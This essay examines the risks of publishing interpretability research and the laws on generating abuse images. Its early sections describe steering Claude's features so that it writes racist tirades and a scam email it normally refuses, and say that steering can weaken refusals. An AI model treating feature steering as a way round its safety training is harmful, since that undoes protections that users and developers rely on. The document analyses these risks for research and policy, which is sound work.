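When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist tirades and passages condemning them, in which it called itself biased and said it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this "unnerving", both because the content was offensive and because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

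They did not test that interpretation. A simpler one is that online text containing slurs often also contains angry replies to them, so a feature for hatred might promote both. Also, 20 is twice the top of their usual range. The experiment shows what someone can force the model to write, which is very different from what it writes for users. The researchers make the same point, and compare the intervention to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist.

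The researchers were restrained in presenting the result. They quote only from the self-criticism and don't identify the feature. They also left examples of the hateful features out of the main text, which they considered unnecessary. The main text discusses a milder feature, for awareness of gender bias in professions, which made Claude refer to a nurse as "she" and explain that most nurses have historically been women.

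An appendix lists about 90 features that may matter for safety, six of them under toxicity, hate and abuse. Each has a short description, and a note at the top warns of hateful content and violence in the examples, which come from public datasets. This is close to what Kirk and colleagues recommend. The researchers' handling of a general harm feature is harder to follow. They declined to link to its examples because they were unpleasant, yet the appendix lists a feature with a very similar description, oddly under power-seeking, that may be the same one.

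Templeton and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in May 2026 without changing the wording of their account of the hatred experiment.

### Anthropic's argument about misuse

When it announced the research, Anthropic argued that the work had added no capabilities to Claude and had only identified the parts of the model involved in capabilities it already had. Users can't manipulate features as the researchers did. The company added that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards in "much simpler ways".

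This argument is convincing for the hatred feature. The direction dᵢ means nothing in another model, so even a reader who knew all its numbers couldn't use it without Claude's weights, which Anthropic keeps private. The company also withheld Claude's size and some details of the plots, for both safety and competitive reasons.

The argument is also fairly strong for a feature that responds to scam emails. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one with this feature set to 10 times its maximum activation. Steering therefore overcame the model's safety training. But the email was a vague plea for a million dollars with blanks for the names, and a fraudster could easily get a better one from an open model.

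One of the paper's own tests is partial evidence against the claim that simpler methods exist. The researchers took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect by averaging and subtracting the activity from a few example prompts. This worked in only two cases. One of the five failures concerned the production of an illegal drug. A ready-made feature may therefore be more effective than a direction computed from a handful of examples.

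However, the researchers chose the seven cases because the features had worked, which biases the comparison. They also acknowledge that other methods may do as well or better with more examples. The Stanford project *AxBench*, whose features Neuronpedia hosts, addresses the same question and is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Anthropic's claim also covers methods that remove a model's safeguards altogether, after which nobody would need to steer it.

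The argument doesn't cover people who can steer a model without having its weights, for example through a public website. The website's operator decides which features to offer, but blocking features on a list of forbidden topics won't prevent every risk. Even steering toward something harmless can weaken a model's refusals, according to work that Ong and colleagues cite.

### How developers release features for open models

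In September 2024, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, opened a chat interface that let people steer Meta's Llama 3. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had filtered out a large portion of the harmful features and their examples, as well as user inputs and model outputs that broke its rules.

Goodfire took a similar approach with Ember, its later steering service. McGrath explains in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content, filtered user inputs and model outputs, and considered requests from safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features.

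In January 2025 Goodfire let anyone download the autoencoders for two newer Llama models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents the release as a way to speed up interpretability research. The download pages state that Goodfire had removed "toxic features" and that safety researchers can request those features.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30 percent of the features for the smaller model and 3.5 percent for the larger one. These figures include dead features, which never or almost never respond to anything. In Anthropic's three autoencoders, between 2 and 65 percent of the features were dead, so Goodfire's percentages are very weak evidence of how many features were harmful.

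Removing a feature from an autoencoder doesn't remove the concept from Llama. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can train another autoencoder on the same model, and Goodfire names the public dataset and the layer it used. The removal therefore mainly stops casual misuse. The filters on inputs and outputs protected only Goodfire's own services, and by February 2026 it had deprecated its demo and programming interface. Of these barriers, only the feature removal still applies to people who downloaded the autoencoders.

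Removing features can also hinder safety research, because someone studying how a model refuses requests may need the features that a cautious developer takes out. When Claude refused to explain how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the start of the refusal was the general harm feature that Templeton and colleagues declined to illustrate. It responds to text about drugs, theft, slurs and violence, so a filter for harmful topics would probably delete it. Anthropic likewise presumes that the scam feature helps Claude recognize scams and warn people about them.

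It's also hard to tell whether a filter has worked. Neuronpedia shows a feature from Goodfire's released set with the machine-written label "provide harmful output". Goodfire may have missed it, but the feature could equally respond to requests for harmful material or to refusals. To find out, someone would have to look at the text that activates it and steer with it.

Google DeepMind released a large collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models in 2024. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) list problems they hope outsiders will use the collection to study, including how to detect and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and how to find new ones. The list sets no conditions on who should attempt this and doesn't mention any withheld features.

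Defensive use and misuse are difficult to separate because people who fix jailbreaks have to find them first. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked on defense by strengthening features involved in refusal. This made a model more robust against unsafe prompts but reduced its general capabilities.

Neuronpedia, which also lets visitors steer with the features it lists, is the most permissive. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2025, forbids illegal use and abuse of other users. The terms include no rules about harmful features or content warnings, and the site's operators write that they aren't sure how anyone could use it illegally. Feature labels give visitors some notice. For example, Neuronpedia describes one GPT-2 feature as responding to terms for offensive or harmful content. The site also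 hosts a set of features specifically for studying the harmful behavior of misaligned personas in open models.

For features that concern only offensive language, this openness seems reasonable, although adding a warning before the examples would take almost no effort. The risk of publishing features for dangerous knowledge depends much more on how capable the model is. Goodfire argued in 2024 that releasing autoencoders for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect biological risks or persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. That argument doesn't apply to stronger models, and Goodfire promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew. Anthropic's researchers want to know which features must be active for Claude to give advice on weapons of mass destruction. Publishing the answer for a capable open model would be much riskier than publishing anything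 about slurs.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Safety researchers have argued more about a different danger, that interpretability will help developers build more powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses work that tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. The paper is not about offensive outputs, but its reasoning applies to the methods and code that researchers release with those outputs.

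Hobbhahn and Chan's case for publishing is that safety probably requires many people to build on one another's work, that newcomers can't join a field they can't read about, and that researchers check their results more carefully when others will see them. But a discovery could also suggest a better network design, or a tool could help developers test changes faster. Two papers on more capable models had cited Anthropic's work on a mechanism called induction heads as a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where trying to make a network more interpretable had itself made it more capable, but they thought this might change once the tools became good enough to be useful.

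They propose matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would first show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, and could then share it on a specialist forum, in a preprint and finally at a conference. They consider further examples of a known phenomenon very low-risk. A harmful output or another offensive feature belongs in that category, because developers learn nothing from it about how to build a stronger model.

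The people they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large, open field. He thought the choice of research topic mattered more than publication rules, since most work that would directly cause harm if published isn't worth doing. Stephen Casper also argued that researchers should often avoid such work. Nate Soares preferred a community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to make models more powerful.

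One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publishing favored safety because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on making models more powerful. Another replied that interpretability seemed harmless only because it still explained so little, and that any understanding deep enough to make a model safe would also help people build a stronger one. A third quoted the argument that software tools improve when thousands of people use and correct them, and that secrecy would prevent this.

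One commenter usefully compared harmful outputs to nuclear physics. It may make sense to withhold a specific result that could lead to a bomb, but withholding physics in general because it is vaguely connected to bombs achieves almost nothing. Similarly, a researcher who wants to restrict a feature or a piece of code should be able to say what it would let readers do that they couldn't do before.

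Later evidence on the original worry is mixed. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that concern about one new network design, H3, had helped prompt the 2023 post. Chan knew of no design inspired by interpretability that had produced a real advance that lasted as models grew, but warned that a single success could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits many fundamental improvements to the study of attention, a mechanism that lets a model combine information from different parts of its input. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because that essay counts informal analysis as interpretability. None of these examples involves someone using a published feature to produce abuse.

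### Whether published outputs return as training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a harmful output that a researcher posts could end up in a later model's data. Hobbhahn and Chan raised the related possibility that future models might be trained on text about how they work and how people test their safety. They expected some of this text to get past any filter, which is reasonable, but they gave no example.

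Writing about language models ends up in the training data of later ones. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the limitations of ChatGPT and similar models, probably because Claude was trained on discussions of them. This doesn't show that its training data also included harmful outputs from research papers.

Goodfire's experience is the closest documented case. The company trained its autoencoders on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with language models. It later removed harmful features, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crime, and attributes them to parts of that collection. Published conversations had therefore affected a later tool. But an autoencoder only describes Llama's activity, so training one doesn't change how Llama behaves. The conversations also came from ordinary users rather than interpretability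 experiments.

The Chinese spam phrases that gpt-oss recognized are a weaker hint. The models may have learned some of them from filter lists on GitHub, though nobody has shown this. If they did, the people who published those lists to block spam also taught the models what the phrases meant.

The few examples in a typical paper are unlikely to have much effect on models later trained on them. Ten thousand tokens of harmful output in a training set of a trillion tokens would be one part in 100 million. A public archive with millions of raw outputs is a more realistic concern, particularly if other sites copy it. Researchers can put such an archive behind a password, which keeps web crawlers out but still lets critics ask for access. Researchers could check whether published outputs end up in training data by searching public datasets, such as recent releases of Common Crawl, for exact passages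 from earlier papers.

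## Where the law limits generating and publishing

Some harmful outputs are illegal to keep even in a password-protected archive. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In many countries it is an offense to make or possess it, with little or no exception for research, so adding a warning or blurring a figure doesn't make it lawful to publish. A researcher whose program saves such an image to disk may have broken the law before anyone looks at the file.

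In the UK, it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law covers pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A crude picture generated from noise might not look like a photograph, but a separate offense covers "prohibited images" of children, which don't have to look real. Neither offense seems to have been tested on an image from model inversion.

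### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented discovery of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in AI research was in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion. Earlier auditors of LAION's data had found pornography and hateful captions, which they could look at. Thiel (2023) had to use a different method in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, because most US institutions, including Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, can't legally view CSAM even to verify it, according to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

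The team relied on hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes for images they have already identified. An image x matches the list if, for any known image k,

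distance(h(x), h(k)) ≤ t

where h is the hash function and t is a small tolerance. The comparison uses only the codes, so the researcher doesn't have to see the picture or keep a copy.

Hash lists miss images that nobody has identified yet, so the team also looked for entries similar to the known images and used classifiers to pick out other candidates, which outside organizations then checked. A classifier alone would have been useless at this scale, because wrongly flagging one harmless image in 10,000 would produce about 585,000 false flags among the 5.85 billion entries.

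The search found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), and outside organizations confirmed 1,008, or about one entry in 5.8 million. Someone who inspected 10,000 random entries would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding a confirmed instance.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. LAION (2023) pointed out that the dataset contains only links, not images. This may matter for LAION's own liability, but it doesn't help people who downloaded the linked images to train a model. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group advised anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or clean it with the help of intermediaries, though this advice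 had no official force.

On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with help from Stanford and two child-protection organizations, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION compared its entries with their lists and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The Decoder describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit applies only to known material, since the lists couldn't include images that nobody had identified. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new release and delete the same entries.

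Thiel praised the cleanup but wanted developers to withdraw "tainted models" too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That week the company Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had identified as the most popular model for explicit images. As with CLIP, the removal didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

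The finding matters for model inversion because LAION-2B, which was used to train one of the models in the celebrity experiment, is the English-language part of LAION-5B. It is unclear how many of the illegal links were in that part, and nobody has shown that an inversion can recover such an image. But researchers who invert these models can't assume that the training data contained no illegal images. Checking hashes against a list of known images won't protect them, because inversion generates new images. They have to rely on a classifier, which can make errors, and on their choice of prompts, which should exclude prompts about children if the model tends to sexualize people.

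### NudeNet

A smaller dataset created the same problem for people who build detectors. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 web images, and its developers used it to train a nudity classifier, the kind of tool researchers use to screen a model's outputs. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that the dataset included abuse images. More than 120 of them showed known or identified victims, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*.

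The dataset had been available on a site for sharing research data since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited or used it. That number overstates how many researchers had the images, because people can cite a dataset or run a classifier trained on it without downloading the images. Those who did download it may have had illegal files for six years without knowing. According to entry 1349 of the AI Incident Database, the dataset came down after the Centre gave notice. Using a finished classifier is much safer than downloading images to train one, for someone who only wants to screen outputs.

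### The UK's defense for authorized testers

A developer who tests whether a model can produce abuse material creates some if the test succeeds. In November 2025 the UK government told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament provided for a defense that will protect only testers authorized by a minister, but nobody can use it yet. The relevant sections, in force since June 29, 2026, only allow a minister to create the defense through regulations, which both Houses must approve. The government doesn't appear to have made any such regulations by early December. The minister can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse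 images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The defense could cover more than abuse images. Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it would extend to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The final list of offenses also includes publishing obscene material and sending indecent messages, which can involve text as well as pictures.

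Interpretability research does not fit the scheme well. Under the Act, the purpose of testing must be to investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or to test whether it can. Kazemi and colleagues were studying what CLIP had learned when they got the flagged landscapes. If a similar experiment accidentally produced an illegal image, the work might not count as "testing" under the Act. The defense would therefore suit organizations that deliberately seek such material under supervision, but might not help people who come across it by accident. An independent researcher would probably also struggle to get authorized.

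The same Act makes it an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator". The offense had not come into force by August 2026. The definition covers "information in electronic form", so it could in principle apply to a steering direction as well as a whole model. But the information must be made or adapted for creating abuse images, and the government's factsheet says the offense targets people who optimize models for that purpose. Ordinary inversion code, or an autoencoder with millions of features, should therefore fall outside the offense. A researcher who isolated and published a single direction because it made a model produce abuse images would be in a much weaker legal position. There are defenses for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, but none for research in general.

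The rules for some violent pornography restrict researchers less. A new offense in the Act covers realistic pornographic images of strangulation, though it too had not come into force by August. Someone who possesses such an image has a defense if they prove a legitimate reason for having it, while someone who publishes it must prove a legitimate reason for showing it to the particular people who received it. A researcher could therefore justify sending a file to two reviewers more easily than putting it on a public web page.

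### Testing under US and EU law

In the United States, the law on AI-generated abuse images depends partly on where they are and whom they show. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) is a federal appeals court opinion about images that the defendant allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a minor. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

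On August 25, 2026, a US appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects the private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person and never leave the house. Three Supreme Court decisions bear on the question. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets governments ban even home possession when the images show actual children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court rejected the government's arguments for banning images of children who don't exist. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive in Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) calls the appeals court's ruling "narrow by design" and notes that Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Court to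 clarify the law.

The ruling protects researchers very little. A university laboratory is not a home, and the charges of producing and distributing the images remain. A researcher also can't tell by looking whether a generated face resembles a real child from the training data. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

Federal law gives a narrow defense to someone who possesses fewer than three images. The person must act promptly and in good faith, show the images to nobody except law enforcement, and either report them or take reasonable steps to destroy them. This might help a researcher who came across one image by accident, but not one who ran a test designed to produce hundreds. The UK's scheme for authorized testers doesn't appear to have a US federal equivalent. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give some protection from liability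 to developers who screen their training data for abuse material. It would leave much of the problem unsolved, because screening data is different from generating images to test a model.

In the EU, a 2011 directive requires every member country to criminalize producing, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material, including realistic images of children who don't exist. Its preamble says that countries may provide a defense for scientific or similar purposes, so whether a researcher has one depends on national law. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would address AI-generated material more explicitly. Like the US, the EU doesn't appear to have a common scheme for authorizing testers.

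### Sexualized images of real adults

Sexual images of adults are often legal, but the law is stricter when the images show a real person who hasn't consented. The table compares the main rules that would apply if someone repeated the celebrity inversions today. Kazemi and colleagues published theirs in 2024, before most of these rules took effect.

| | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
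|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended | Directive 2024/1385 |
| Is making the image enough? | No, someone must publish it | Yes | No, someone must make it publicly accessible |
| How real must it look? | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture | Like a photograph or film | As though the person is engaged in sexually explicit activities |
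| Room for research | Good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose | A "reasonable excuse" | National law must respect freedom of the sciences |

Most images inverted from CLIP would probably fall outside the US law, which covers only fakes that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a genuine picture. An inverted image can be recognizable as a certain person and still be obviously artificial. The law will cover more of these images as inversion methods become more realistic, and a method that uses an image generator might already produce a convincing fake. The publication must also cause harm or be intended to. The law's exception for scientific purposes may protect researchers, but it appears to be untested for public papers. Counting flagged files without publishing them is not an offense under this law.

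Since May 2026, the same US law has required platforms for user content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A forum where researchers post early findings could easily count as one, but it is less clear whether a preprint server does.

English law is much stricter because creating the image can be a crime even if nobody else sees it, so blurring the published figure doesn't help if the researcher has already made an unblurred original. The definition of an intimate image includes images of someone wearing only underwear, so the partial nudity in the CLIP study could qualify if the pictures looked enough like photographs.

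The offense requires intention, so it matters whether the researcher sought the material. A researcher who enters a celebrity's name and unexpectedly gets a nude picture can argue that creating it was an accident, but that is much harder to argue about the next 99 pictures from the same prompt. The researcher could still claim that the study was a reasonable excuse, but a court might ask why prompts such as "a woman" wouldn't have answered the research question. Both arguments appear to be untested in court. The new testing defense could eventually cover this offense, though only for authorized people.

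Releasing code that inverts CLIP from any name raises a separate issue, because the code can produce fake intimate images even though its purpose is to study a model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offense of making or supplying generators of such images, and how it applies to research code is also untested. Online services in the UK must now remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report from the person shown, as in the US.

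The EU directive applies only when somebody makes an image and then publishes it without the consent of the person shown, and when this is likely to cause that person serious harm. For fabricated images, it refers to sexually explicit activities, so it may not cover a picture that shows only partial nudity. Member countries have until June 2027 to put it into national law and can go further than it requires. A research team with members in several countries would be wise to follow the strictest of their laws, which for now probably means not making the images at all.

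### What to do on finding abuse material

Official advice to people who come across child abuse material is broadly to stop, avoid copying or sharing it, and report it. In its guidance for schools, the UK government tells staff never to copy, print, share, store or save such images. In an inversion experiment, stopping includes halting the program, which may otherwise save a new version of the picture every few steps, and turning off any automatic backup or shared folder that would copy it.

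The usual ways of checking a research result could make matters worse. Researchers shouldn't send the file to a colleague for a second opinion, upload it to an online classifier or attach it to a report to the model's developer.

In the UK, people can report abuse images to the police or the Internet Watch Foundation. In the US, they can report to law enforcement or through the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The rules on deleting the file differ, so whether to delete it is a question for those authorities or a lawyer. Under the narrow US defense, a person can either destroy the image or report it. In England and Wales, prosecutors have guidance to consider how quickly the person reported the material, how securely they stored it and whether any copying was necessary. A researcher can make the first report by describing the model, the prompt and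 the file's location in writing, without sending the image.
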